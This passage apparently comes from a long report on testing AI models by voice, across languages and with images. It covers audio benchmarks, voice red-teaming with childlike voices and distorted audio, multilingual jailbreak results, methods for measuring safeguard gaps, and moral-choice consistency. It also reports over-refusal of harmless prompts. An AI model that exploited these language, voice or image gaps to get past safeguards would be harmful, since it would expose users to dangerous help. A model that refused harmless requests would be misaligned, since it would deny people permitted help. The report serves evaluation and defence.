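| GPT-Realtime-2, high effort | 96.6% | 39.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra, medium effort | 90.1% | 74.5% | 88.3% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal effort | 71.8% | 30.8% | 88.2% |

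The best scores on Big Bench Audio leave almost no room for a gap between spoken and typed questions. Gemini 4 Live could gain at most 1.7 points if the questions were typed. The gap was much larger for GPT-4o, which scored 92% on a typed version according to Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio*, while its audio version scores 54.3% on the leaderboard. That audio version lost nothing on spoken multiplication, so the older gap also depended on the task. However, the test has become too easy to tell the leading models apart, and it consists of single questions.

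Qwen's model beats GPT-Live-1 by 9 points on those questions and trails it by 20 on τ-Voice. The τ-Voice comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-Live-1 ran with extra instructions and a different kind of simulated caller. On everyday errands, GPT-Realtime-2 succeeded about as often at minimal reasoning effort as at high effort. None of these figures can be compared with a typed result from the same model on the same task, so they help a buyer choose between voice products but don't show how much worse any of them performs when the task is spoken instead of typed.

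### Choosing the voices and the form of the answer

Synthetic speech is cheap and lets the tester reuse a text benchmark, and every recording follows the script. But synthetic speakers rarely hesitate, correct themselves or talk over a television. Google DeepMind (2026) still used synthetic speech to test Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, converting the original typed prompts to audio.

Using a range of synthetic voices helps test whether accents affect a model's answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares three of the company's standard voices with 27 English voices based on speakers from many countries. Accuracy on four benchmarks was marginally, but not significantly, lower with the varied voices. OpenAI noted that background noise, cross-talk and unusual intonation could still change the model's behaviour. A practical compromise is to have people from the intended user group record a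 random sample of the test questions, then compare the model's answers to these recordings with its answers to synthetic versions. To measure the effect of noise, the tester can mix the same noise into the same clean recordings at several volumes.

Speaking the answer may lower accuracy independently of hearing the question. The tester can separate the two effects by testing every combination of spoken and typed questions and answers, as Artificial Analysis did for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Spoken answers can also be scored wrongly, because a program usually has to transcribe them before grading. In VERA, the word error rate for the systems' spoken replies ranged from 7.5% to 19.8%. A transcription error in one digit can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, so someone should listen to a sample of the answers marked wrong.

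Single questions are better suited than conversations to comparing speech with text, because the spoken and written versions can use the same words. In a conversation, the user's second remark depends on the model's first reply. Conversations are still needed to support claims about how models perform in actual use. People may not prefer the model that completes the most tasks. In Artificial Analysis (2026), the model that users liked most in August completed 74.6% of its tasks, while the most successful model completed 94.7%.

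### Testing safeguards by voice

In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safeguards by converting its existing text tests to speech and grading transcripts of the replies. Responses were "not unsafe" in 95% of typed cases and 93% of spoken ones, and the model avoided needless refusals in 81% and 82%. OpenAI concluded that refusals learned from text had carried over well to speech. The unsafe share rose from 5% to 7%, but with fewer than about a thousand prompts, such a difference could easily be due to chance.

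Converting written prompts to speech tests how a model handles requests whose harm lies in the words. It doesn't test whether the model notices that a caller sounds like a child or is crying. A safeguard that checks only a transcript also misses these cues, and GPT-4o's moderation filter worked on transcripts. Converted prompts also don't reproduce long, wandering conversations in which a user keeps pressing for something the model has refused.

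OpenAI tested GPT-Live in July 2026 on two sets of audio. One was synthetic speech written to probe difficult cases in its policies, and the other came from users who had agreed to share their conversations. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the older Advanced Voice Mode, and higher scores are safer.

| Category | Real users' prompts, older / new | Synthetic prompts, older / new |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 / 0.97 | 0.63 / 0.97 |
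| Self-harm | 0.89 / 0.96 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.57 / 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.72 / 0.91 |

The synthetic prompts alone suggest a clear improvement on emotional reliance, but the real ones show a small, statistically insignificant decline there and no change on mental health. OpenAI explains that real users' prompts are often more ambiguous and come with longer histories, and it treats the two sets as complementary.

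Both sets probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled poorly. A new model can look better on such a selection just by failing on different prompts. OpenAI also says it transcribed the real users' audio before generating a response, but doesn't specify whether the model received the recording or the transcript. If it received the transcript, the test used real users' requests without their voices.

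Human testers filled some of the gaps. Before release, OpenAI had them attack the model in several languages with its external filters switched off. Their methods included childlike voices, impersonation and distorted audio. OpenAI reports that later rounds confirmed that its fixes worked, but it gives no success rates, so outsiders can't judge how hard the remaining attacks are to carry out.

The GPT-Live results don't include the same requests in typed form, so they can't show whether the product would also refuse a spoken request that it refuses in text. A tester can check by sending each request as text and as speech, using several recordings that differ only in the speaker's age or mood. If the voice model passes some requests to another model, the test set needs both those requests and ones the voice model answers itself. OpenAI relies on the receiving model's safeguards for delegated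 work, which don't cover what the voice model says on its own.

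## Testing capability and safeguards in several languages

A model that answers exam questions almost as well in Swahili as in English may still refuse dangerous requests less reliably in Swahili. Testers therefore have to measure capability and safeguards separately in each language. Capability is easier to measure, because a translated exam question usually has the same correct answer as the original and a program can check it.

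### Capability by language

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores for the company's current models on Global-MMLU, which extends the MMLU exam to 42 languages. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score, not the share of questions the model answered correctly. The table shows six of the 14 languages Anthropic compares with English.

| Language | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
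|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 87.0% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| Swahili | 94.0% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Bengali | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Hindi | 96.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 97.7% | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Spanish | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

If Haiku 5.5 answered 85% of the English questions correctly, a relative score of 87.0% would mean it answered about 74% of the Yoruba questions correctly.

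For Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, the gap is at most 1.5% in all 14 languages. Haiku 5.5 lags mainly in Yoruba, Swahili and Bengali, and scores at least 96.6% in the other eleven. These figures show that the gap is smaller in stronger models, and that most of what remains is in languages with less training text. They cover only current models, so they can't show how fast the gap has narrowed.

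Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here. Anthropic left out questions that its safety classifiers blocked or that the model didn't answer, which removed up to 1.7% of the questions behind a score, more than any of Fable 5.2's gaps. All the models ran at the highest reasoning effort, so a product that uses less effort may have a wider gap. Since the questions come from an exam written in English, the scores are weaker evidence about local knowledge, as Thellmann and colleagues' results for Swedish facts showed.

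### A joint test by government institutes

High capability scores in a language don't show that a model's safeguards work in that language. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and when they do, it covers only a few high-resource languages.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, published in January 2026, reports a joint test of how well safeguards carry over across languages. Institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations, though they translated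 only part of the set into some languages. Human annotators then judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant.

Averaged over the languages, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The institutes did not name the models in the results. In every language, both stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results. The models did worst on jailbreak prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them.

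English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, one model's acceptability was about 8% lower in English than in its best other language, and the second model's was about 14% lower. Comparing English with whichever language scored best exaggerates the difference, because one of several languages will usually score high by luck.

In the Cantonese results, the average hides changes in individual responses, because the models gave acceptable answers only in English about as often as they gave them only in Cantonese. The Cantonese set did not include jailbreaks, the category with the weakest safeguards.

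Across all languages, the institutes attributed more than 80% of the mismatches with English to real differences in content rather than to the annotators' judgement. Some of those differences could still be due to chance, because the analysis uses a single run per language. The institutes did run the English set three times and the Japanese set twice, and considered the results consistent enough.

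They also compared a judge model's verdicts with those of the annotators. The two disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. The disagreement in Japanese was larger than the whole gap the exercise found between languages, so a tester who relied on the judge alone could have missed a real gap or reported a false one.

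### Separating the causes of an unsafe response

A count of unsafe responses does not show why the model gave them. When a model responds unsafely to a Swahili prompt, its safeguards might be weak in every language, or the prompt might be unusually hard to recognise as harmful. The model might also be worse at Swahili, or the translation might have changed the request.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate them with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Their test-takers were 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most models at several levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. The questions came from MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages, including English,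 Chinese, Italian, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, giving 1.9 million responses. A judge model, GPT-5.2, graded the responses, and the researchers converted its grades to "safe" or "unsafe".

They modelled the probability of a safe response as:

*P*(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability, and the other symbols mean:

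- **θ, model robustness:** how reliably the model responds safely in general
- **δ, the model's adjustment for the language:** how much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) this particular model is in that language
- **β, prompt hardness:** how hard it is to respond safely to the prompt in English
- **γ, language difficulty:** how much harder the language makes every prompt, for every model
- **τ, prompt-specific gap:** how much harder this prompt is in this language than β and γ would predict
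- **α, discrimination:** how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

For English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

Suppose a prompt has a discrimination of 1 and a hardness of −2, so it is fairly easy to handle safely, and a model has a robustness of 1. In English, the probability of a safe response is σ(1 − (−2)) = σ(3), or about 95%. In another language, suppose the language difficulty is 0.3 and the prompt-specific gap is 1.2, with no adjustment for this model. The probability falls to σ(1 − (−2 + 0.3 + 1.2)) = σ(1.5), or about 82%. The language difficulty alone would have lowered it only to 94%. Most of the drop comes from the prompt-specific gap, so the tester should check the prompt's translation before concluding that the model is unsafe in the language.

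The same two terms have a larger effect on a borderline prompt. If the prompt's hardness is 1, the model responds safely 50% of the time in English and 18% of the time in the other language. The added difficulty is 1.5 in both cases, but it lowers the rate of safe responses by 13 percentage points on the easy prompt and 32 on the borderline one. Two models can therefore show very different gaps in percentage points even if changing the language adds the same difficulty for both.

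Adding the prompt-specific term raised the formula's score from 0.888 to 0.940 on responses that the researchers had held back, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The formula was less useful for a new developer's models. When the researchers held back a whole model family, it scored 0.834, lower than the 0.863 they got by using the other families' average safety rate for each prompt and language.

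### Anchor prompts

The data alone can't separate the difficulty of a language from the prompt-specific gaps. If γ for Swahili goes up by 0.5 and every τ for Swahili goes down by 0.5, the formula predicts the same responses. To separate the two, the tester needs *anchor items*, which are prompts whose difficulty is assumed to differ between languages only because of the general difficulty of each language.

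Zhang and colleagues set aside prompts that almost always or almost never received safe responses, because these carry little information. From the rest, they chose the 40 whose statistical behaviour differed least between English and the other languages. They assumed the gaps for these prompts were close to zero and measured the gaps for the other 275 relative to them. They also assumed most gaps are small, so the formula assigns a large gap only if the responses strongly support it.

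They tested this method on simulated data with planted gaps. When the gaps made equal numbers of prompts harder and easier, at most about 4% of the chosen anchors had a gap. But when half of the prompts had a gap and all the gaps made them harder, 60% of the anchors had one, which is worse than choosing at random. With a mixture resembling the real data, the share ranged from 2.5% to 27%, depending on how many prompts had gaps.

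The method could therefore attribute the effects of a consistent translation flaw to the difficulty of the language. For example, if a translator made most requests sound slightly more innocent, the anchors would probably include many of these prompts, and the formula would attribute the resulting unsafe responses to the language.

The list of prompts with the largest gaps also depends on the reference language. When Zhang and colleagues used each of the other nine languages as the reference, the top-100 lists from two analyses shared on average only a little over half of their entries. Such a list can help a tester decide which translations to inspect first, but it isn't a definitive list of a model's weaknesses.

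### Models that were least safe in English

Early research found safeguards to be strongest in English. *All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced the XSafety benchmark and tested four models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. All four produced unsafe responses far more often in other languages than in English, especially in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese.

Zhang and colleagues found many exceptions. Of their 61 configurations, 22 gave the largest share of unsafe responses in English: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. If the ten languages were equally safe, English would be the least safe in about six configurations by chance. The 22 aren't independent, since the 16 Grok configurations come from four models, but the proportion was similar when the researchers counted each model once (6 of 16).

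The size of the reversal varied. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The figures were 35.4% and 18.8% with reasoning turned off, and 10.0% and 6.8% with reasoning. DeepSeek's reversal matters less in practice, because only about 3% of its responses were unsafe across all ten languages.

A model might look safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the request and so gave no useful answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, flag Grok's responses that showed signs of incomprehension, such as a request for a translation or an answer unrelated to the prompt. They then left out the flagged responses, along with any that the developer's interface had blocked.

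| Language | Unsafe responses | Responses showing incomprehension | Unsafe after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

Even if all these misunderstandings had been unsafe responses, English would still be the least safe of the four languages. The researchers also read 300 prompt-response pairs from the configurations that did worst in English. They found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages.

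The audit counted every refusal as genuine, so it could have missed cases where a model recognised an alarming word but not the rest of the sentence, and refused without knowing what the user wanted. Testers can check for this by sending harmless requests that contain the same words. If the model refuses those too, it is reacting cautiously to the words without understanding the requests.

The reversal also appeared on XSafety, where English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, so a quirk of MultiJail probably didn't cause it. But eight GPT configurations now showed it, and eight fewer Grok configurations did than on MultiJail, so a model can be least safe in English on one set of prompts and not on another. Zhang and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

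*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) also found gaps in both directions, in open models. The study used harmful prompts in up to 60 languages, built from two English benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuardMix. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that received unsafe help and, in the last column, the share of harmless prompts, built from HarmBench, that the model refused.

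| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 31.8% |

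On HarmBench, Olmo had a perfect safety score in English and Llama had the worst of the five models, but Olmo had the worst score on the translated prompts. Gemma was less safe in English than in translation on one benchmark and safer on the other. Part of this reversal could be chance, since only 13 of Gemma's 200 English responses on HarmBench were unsafe.

The columns differ in content as well as language. To make the translated prompts, Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the harmful terms in each request with others of the same kind, but the English columns use the original requests. Some of Olmo's 13.7% may therefore come from the new terms. A cleaner comparison would use the new terms in English too.

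GPT-OSS has low rates partly because it refuses so often, although the last column probably overstates how often it refuses harmless prompts. Safety experts who spoke the languages reviewed a sample of the prompts labeled harmless and agreed with the label only 65% of the time.

### Counting only prompts handled safely in English

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. When a model had handled a prompt safely in English, it responded unsafely to the translation 21.9% of the time on average for the best model and 44.4% for the worst. Welo Data (2025), a company that sells multilingual training data, announced what appears to be the same study. Its announcement mentions 210,000 pairs of models and prompts, which works out at about 270 prompts per model and language, on subjects such as hate, self-harm, violence and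 misinformation.

These results seem to contradict the English reversal, but both can be true of the same model. Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful prompts in English and Hausa:

| | Safe in Hausa | Unsafe in Hausa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe in English** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Unsafe in English** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model responds unsafely to 30% of the prompts in English and 20% in Hausa, so it is less safe in English, as Grok was in Zhang and colleagues' data. Migone's measure gives a rate of 14%, because 10 of the 70 prompts that got safe responses in English got unsafe ones in Hausa. The measure leaves out the 30 prompts that got unsafe responses in English, including the 20 that the model handled safely in Hausa, so it can never show that a model is less safe in English.

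The right measure depends on the claim being tested. To decide whether Hausa speakers get a less safe product than English speakers, a tester should compare the two totals, 30% and 20%. Migone's measure suits a tester who already has English results and wants to know how far the model's safe responses carry over to another language. To assess the risk from an attacker who can use either language, a tester should use the 40 prompts that received an unsafe response in at least one of them.

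Chance can inflate Migone's measure. Suppose a model responds safely to each prompt 90% of the time in both languages. If the tester keeps only the prompts that were safe in one English run, 10% of them will get an unsafe response in Hausa, even though the language made no difference. A second English run on the same prompts would also produce about 10% unsafe responses, so only the excess over that figure in Hausa is a presentation effect. This correction matters most for low-resource languages, where Zhang and colleagues found that models' responses varied most from one run to the next.

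Migone also found that the measure doesn't produce a stable ranking. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on which of three methods was used to restrict the analysis to safe English responses, even though the responses were the same and all three methods were meant to estimate the same quantity. The choice of method can matter because each model handled a different set of prompts safely in English. A cautious model's set includes many difficult prompts, while a permissive model's set includes mainly the obvious ones, on which it is also more likely to respond safely in translation. Scoring every model only on the prompts that all of them handled safely would make the comparison fairer, but would leave out the hardest cases.

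The choice of languages is another reason the two studies differ. All 78 of Migone's translated versions were in low-resource languages, whereas Zhang and colleagues also included Chinese, Italian and Korean. Migone found that the risk was concentrated in certain language families, and that most models had trouble with the same ones. But the translations also tended to fail in these languages, so it is unclear how much of the shared pattern comes from the models. The differences between models, however, remained significant after every correction for this problem.

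### Mistranslated prompts

Translation errors can make a model look either more or less safe than it is. In Zhang and colleagues' study, native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of MultiJail's translated prompts. They found 40 to be poor or unintelligible and noticeable faults in another 66, even though human translators had produced the set.

One English prompt asks how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm. The Bengali translation instead asks how to warm a car, and the judge marked 57% of the models' responses to it as unsafe. Explaining how to warm a car doesn't help anyone steal one, so at least some of the responses marked unsafe were probably harmless. The formula gave the prompt a gap of 8.2 in Bengali, one of the two largest in the study.

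Over the whole set, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps. Translation errors matter much more among the extreme cases, which testers are most likely to investigate. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps tend to involve physical harms such as theft and weapons rather than abstract ones such as discrimination. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 that involve theft average 4.0, compared with 2.2 for discrimination. But at least seven of those 18 come from the car prompt in different languages. Without these seven, the average for theft falls to 2.1, about the same as for discrimination. The average for weapons, 2.7, doesn't depend on the car prompt.

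An accurate translation can also change what a request means to its reader. Native speakers reviewed 30 accurately translated prompts with very large gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12. Some of these prompts mentioned American institutions or slurs that mean little elsewhere, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. The sample is small, so this only suggests that culture contributes to the gaps.

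The quality of machine translation varies widely between languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) translated 296 harmful requests into several languages and had Gemini 3.1 Pro check whether each translation fully kept the original request's meaning and harmful intent.

| Language | Translations that passed |
|---|---|
| Haitian Creole | 96.6% |
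| Swahili | 91.2% |
| Lao | 88.5% |
| Igbo | 74.0% |

About a quarter of the Igbo requests failed the check, so comparing Igbo with Haitian Creole on the full set would partly measure differences in translation quality. A tester can repeat the analysis on only the requests that passed in every language. People should also check a sample of the translations, because a model that translates Igbo poorly may also be poor at spotting errors in it.

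### Misunderstanding that looks like safety

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request usually can't help with it. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, call this "safety-by-failure". They sent harmful requests in 12 languages to three models that accept text and images. Two of them, PALO and PARROT, had learned other languages mainly from translated instructions late in training. In languages they handled less well, these two gave fewer unsafe responses but also refused less often, which suggests that they had not understood the requests. Qwen3-VL, which had learned from many languages throughout its training, kept refusing in all 12 languages, and its unsafe rate was lowest in English.

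The tester should report refusals and unsafe responses separately. If both are rare, many of the responses are probably irrelevant or confused. The apparent safety could then disappear when the model gets better at the language, even if its safeguards don't change.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that two models' rates of harmful responses changed in opposite directions between English and Yoruba. GPT-4o Mini's rate rose from 18% to 41%, while the rate for Aya 101, an older multilingual model, fell by 35 percentage points. The study treats such a drop as a sign of safety only if the model also understood the prompts.

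Models sometimes fail to refuse harmful requests even when they haven't misunderstood them. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined models' internal values as they processed harmful and harmless requests. The researchers could still tell the two kinds apart from these values in lower-resource languages, even where the models often failed to refuse. Strengthening the internal pattern associated with harmfulness in Qwen2.5-7B made it refuse harmful requests in those languages more often. So the model had detected that the requests were harmful but hadn't refused them, and more training in understanding the language might not fix this.

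Testers also need safe prompts, because safeguards can fail by refusing harmless requests. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two models in English and 11 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English but only 69.5% in Turkish and 80.6% in Bengali. The other model refused unsafe prompts about equally often in most languages, but it refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

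*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used the same Llama model with different prompts, and counted unsafe responses rather than missing refusals. It found none in 75 English responses and 35 in 375 responses in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog (9.3%). With only 75 responses, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%. The paper contrasts its 9.3% with the 79% that researchers measured on GPT-4 in 2023, and attributes the difference to two more years of multilingual safety training. That may be right, but the rates come from different models, so comparing them can't show how much any one developer's safeguards have improved.

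### Grading responses in other languages

A scorer that works well in English may misclassify a response in another language. The government institutes noticed that models tended to avoid a direct refusal in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, where it would sound impolite. A program that looks for translations of "I can't help with that" would miss many indirect refusals and make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

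Length can distort scores in a similar way. *AfriGuard* (2026) measured refusals in ten African languages with two automatic evaluators and found higher rates with the newer one. The researchers think this is partly because the older evaluator could process less text and cut off more of the input. African languages usually need more tokens per word than English, so the same token limit removes more of a response in those languages. Testers should check how often responses in each language reach the length limit of the model or the evaluator.

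Judge models also agree with one another less in some languages. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the same 9,450 responses, agreement was highest in Korean (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80) and lowest in Javanese (0.66). The choice of judge also affected the overall rates of unsafe responses. GPT-4o mini's rate was 6.6% when GPT-5.2 was the judge and 9.7% when Claude was. This difference is larger than many of the gaps between languages that a tester might want to measure.

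Two people also checked 300 of GPT-5.2's verdicts and agreed with 93% and 97% of them. This agreement supports the overall figures better than the figures for each language, which are based on only 30 responses each. The human graders had to rely on Google Translate for most languages, so they could have missed details that a native speaker would notice.

Developers sometimes translate responses into English before grading them. *Command A* (2025), the technical report for a model from Cohere, describes safety tests that used the same prompts in nine languages. The developers translated the responses in some languages and graded the rest in the original, depending on which method worked better on a separate set of examples. This may give the most accurate grades within each language, but a difference between two languages can then come from the grading method rather than the model. To check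 for this, a tester can grade a sample from every language both ways and have native speakers decide the cases where the two grades differ.

The judge also has to see the prompt that the model received. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* graded each response against the English original, so the judge didn't have to read a harder language. But if the translation has turned a dangerous request into a harmless one, the judge can mistake a sensible answer for a failure to refuse. Giving the judge both versions and having it flag any mismatch for a native speaker would catch some of these errors.

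## Testing whether moral and political choices stay the same

Moral and political questions, such as whether to report a friend for cheating or how to vote on a pension reform, often have no correct answer to score against. This makes them different from exam questions, which keep their correct answers when translated, and dangerous requests, which a model should refuse in any language. A tester can still check whether the model makes the same choice when only the presentation changes.

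### Scoring choices without an answer key

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) measures cultural values with scenarios that offer two defensible actions, one at each end of a scale such as traditional to secular. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall at one end. A score of 60% means little if it becomes 40% when the topic or language changes, so the researchers tested 20 models under several conditions and tested 11 of those models in Russian as well as English. Scores sometimes moved by more than a fifth of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. A claim that one model leans more secular than another would therefore be safer than a claim about how often either makes the secular choice.

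Models also tend to favour an option because of its position or label. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same position up to 92% of the time. A tester should present each pair of options in both orders and record the action the model chose, not the letter that labelled it.

As in metamorphic testing, the tester also needs to change something that should affect the answer, such as the number of lives at stake, and check whether the model responds to that change the same way in every presentation.

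### Moral dilemmas as text and as pictures

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, built such a test, called Moral Dilemma Simulation. It has 84,240 versions of 23 dilemmas, including the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills some people to save others. A program draws each scene in the style of a simple computer game and prints a description of the dilemma on the picture. Six models then answered in three modes:

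- **Text:** the model receives only the typed description.
- **Caption:** the model first describes the picture and copies out the words on it, then answers from those two texts.
- **Image:** the model answers directly from the picture.

Comparing the text and caption versions shows the effect of the added context, since a caption describes the whole scene. Comparing the caption and image versions is meant to show the effect of vision itself.

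One experiment varied only the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed, from 1:10 to 10:1, and measured how often each model chose to act. If a model takes the numbers into account, it acts more often as the ratio rises. With typed descriptions, Llama 3.2 90B acted in about 10% of cases at 1:10 and 60% at 10:1. With images, it acted in 30 to 35% of cases at every ratio. Results with captions mostly resembled those with typed descriptions, so the extra context doesn't explain why the ratio had so little effect with images.

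Yang and colleagues summarise each curve by its slope against the net number of lives saved, which runs from −9 to +9. Based only on the two endpoints, Llama's rate of acting rose by about 2.8 percentage points per net life saved with text and by at most 0.3 with images. The image rates lie in the middle of the text range, so a tester who compared only the overall share of "yes" answers could have missed this difference.

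A flat curve can be reasonable, since someone who believes that killing is never justified would refuse at every ratio. The problem is that the same model's choices depended on the numbers in one presentation but not in another.

The most striking result is harder to interpret. LLaVA-1.6 34B acted about 10% of the time with text and nearly always with images. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that images bypass safety training. But they had chosen this model because it had little safety training, and the numbers in the problem didn't affect its answers to text either. It may have tended to say "yes" to pictures. To check, a tester could reword half the questions so that "yes" means not acting.

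Images also changed how other moral considerations affected the choices. When the harm was a means of saving others rather than a side effect, Llama's odds of acting were about 34% lower with text but 6% higher with images. When the decision-maker stood to gain, LLaVA's odds were 16% lower with text and 58% higher with images.

The results on personal characteristics don't clearly show that images make decisions worse. With text, the models favoured the young over the old, women over men and the poor over the rich, but these preferences nearly disappeared with images. The researchers count this as a failure, but many developers would want a model to ignore a person's sex or wealth when deciding whom to save.

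In another experiment, the characters' traits accounted for 58% of the total influence on Qwen3-VL-8B's choices with captions and 95% with images. Because these are shares of a total, the increase could just mean that the numbers mattered less. Misreading may also have affected some models in that experiment. GPT-4o-mini's transcriptions matched the text on the pictures only 67% on average, partly because it sometimes refused to transcribe them. In the experiment on lives saved, every model's transcriptions matched at least 95%.

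Comparing captions with images doesn't completely isolate the effect of vision. The caption prompt told the model to describe the consequences and the moral conflict, so the model wrote an analysis before it chose. That analysis can't fully explain the difference between the two modes, because most models also weighed the numbers in text mode, without writing one. A fourth version, with the same words on a plain background, would show whether the drawing distracts the model or whether the model handles any text in an image differently from ordinary text.

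### Fast and slow thinking as an explanation

Yang and colleagues explain their results with a psychological theory that distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. In their view, pictures trigger something like intuition in a model, and text encourages deliberation. The experiment gives little support for this, because the models were told to answer only "yes" or "no" in every mode. They therefore had no more room for written deliberation in text mode than in image mode.

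Images made Llama and GPT-4o-mini more willing to harm someone as a means of saving others. The theory seems to predict the opposite, because in people, fast emotional reactions are supposed to make harming someone feel unacceptable even when it would save more lives.

As further evidence, the researchers cite refusals by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were rare in every format by their own figures. The refusal rate fell from 1.06% with text to 0.51% with images in one experiment, and from 0.55% to 0.06% in another. Yet the researchers describe refusals as frequent with text and captions and almost absent with images.

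A simpler explanation is that the models learned to weigh numbers mainly from text and didn't fully carry this over to images. A tester could compare the explanations by letting the models reason in writing in every mode. Sun and colleagues found that training Qwen3-VL-8B to reason as fully from images as from text nearly closed its gap between the two in mathematics. If written reasoning also restored the curves, a lack of reasoning could plausibly have caused the flattening.

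The effect isn't inevitable. Gemini 2.5 Flash weighed the numbers about as well with images as with text, and Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. All six models date from 2024 and 2025, so the test is worth repeating on current models, which may behave differently.

### The language of the question and of the reasoning

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a model's judgments of a story in which a couple refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. The model condemned the parents when it read the story in English and sided with them when it read it in Chinese. It may have understood the Chinese story differently, or it may have judged differently because it reasoned in Chinese. An ordinary comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the language of the story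 and the language of the reasoning change at the same time.

The researchers therefore also tested the mixed cases, such as an English story with reasoning in Chinese. Suppose a model condemns the narrator in these shares of stories:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **Story in English** | 45% | 37% |
| **Story in Chinese** | 43% | 33% |

Changing the language of the reasoning shifts the rate by 8 points in the first row and 10 in the second, an average of 9. Changing the language of the story shifts it by 2 and 4 points, an average of 3. The ordinary comparison uses only the 45% and 33% figures.

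Li and colleagues tested nine models in all four conditions, using 847 dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language of the reasoning shifted the rate of condemnation by an average of 7.2 points, while changing the language of the story shifted it by 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the shifts were 6.9 points for the reasoning and 3.3 for the story. Most models judged more leniently when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese.

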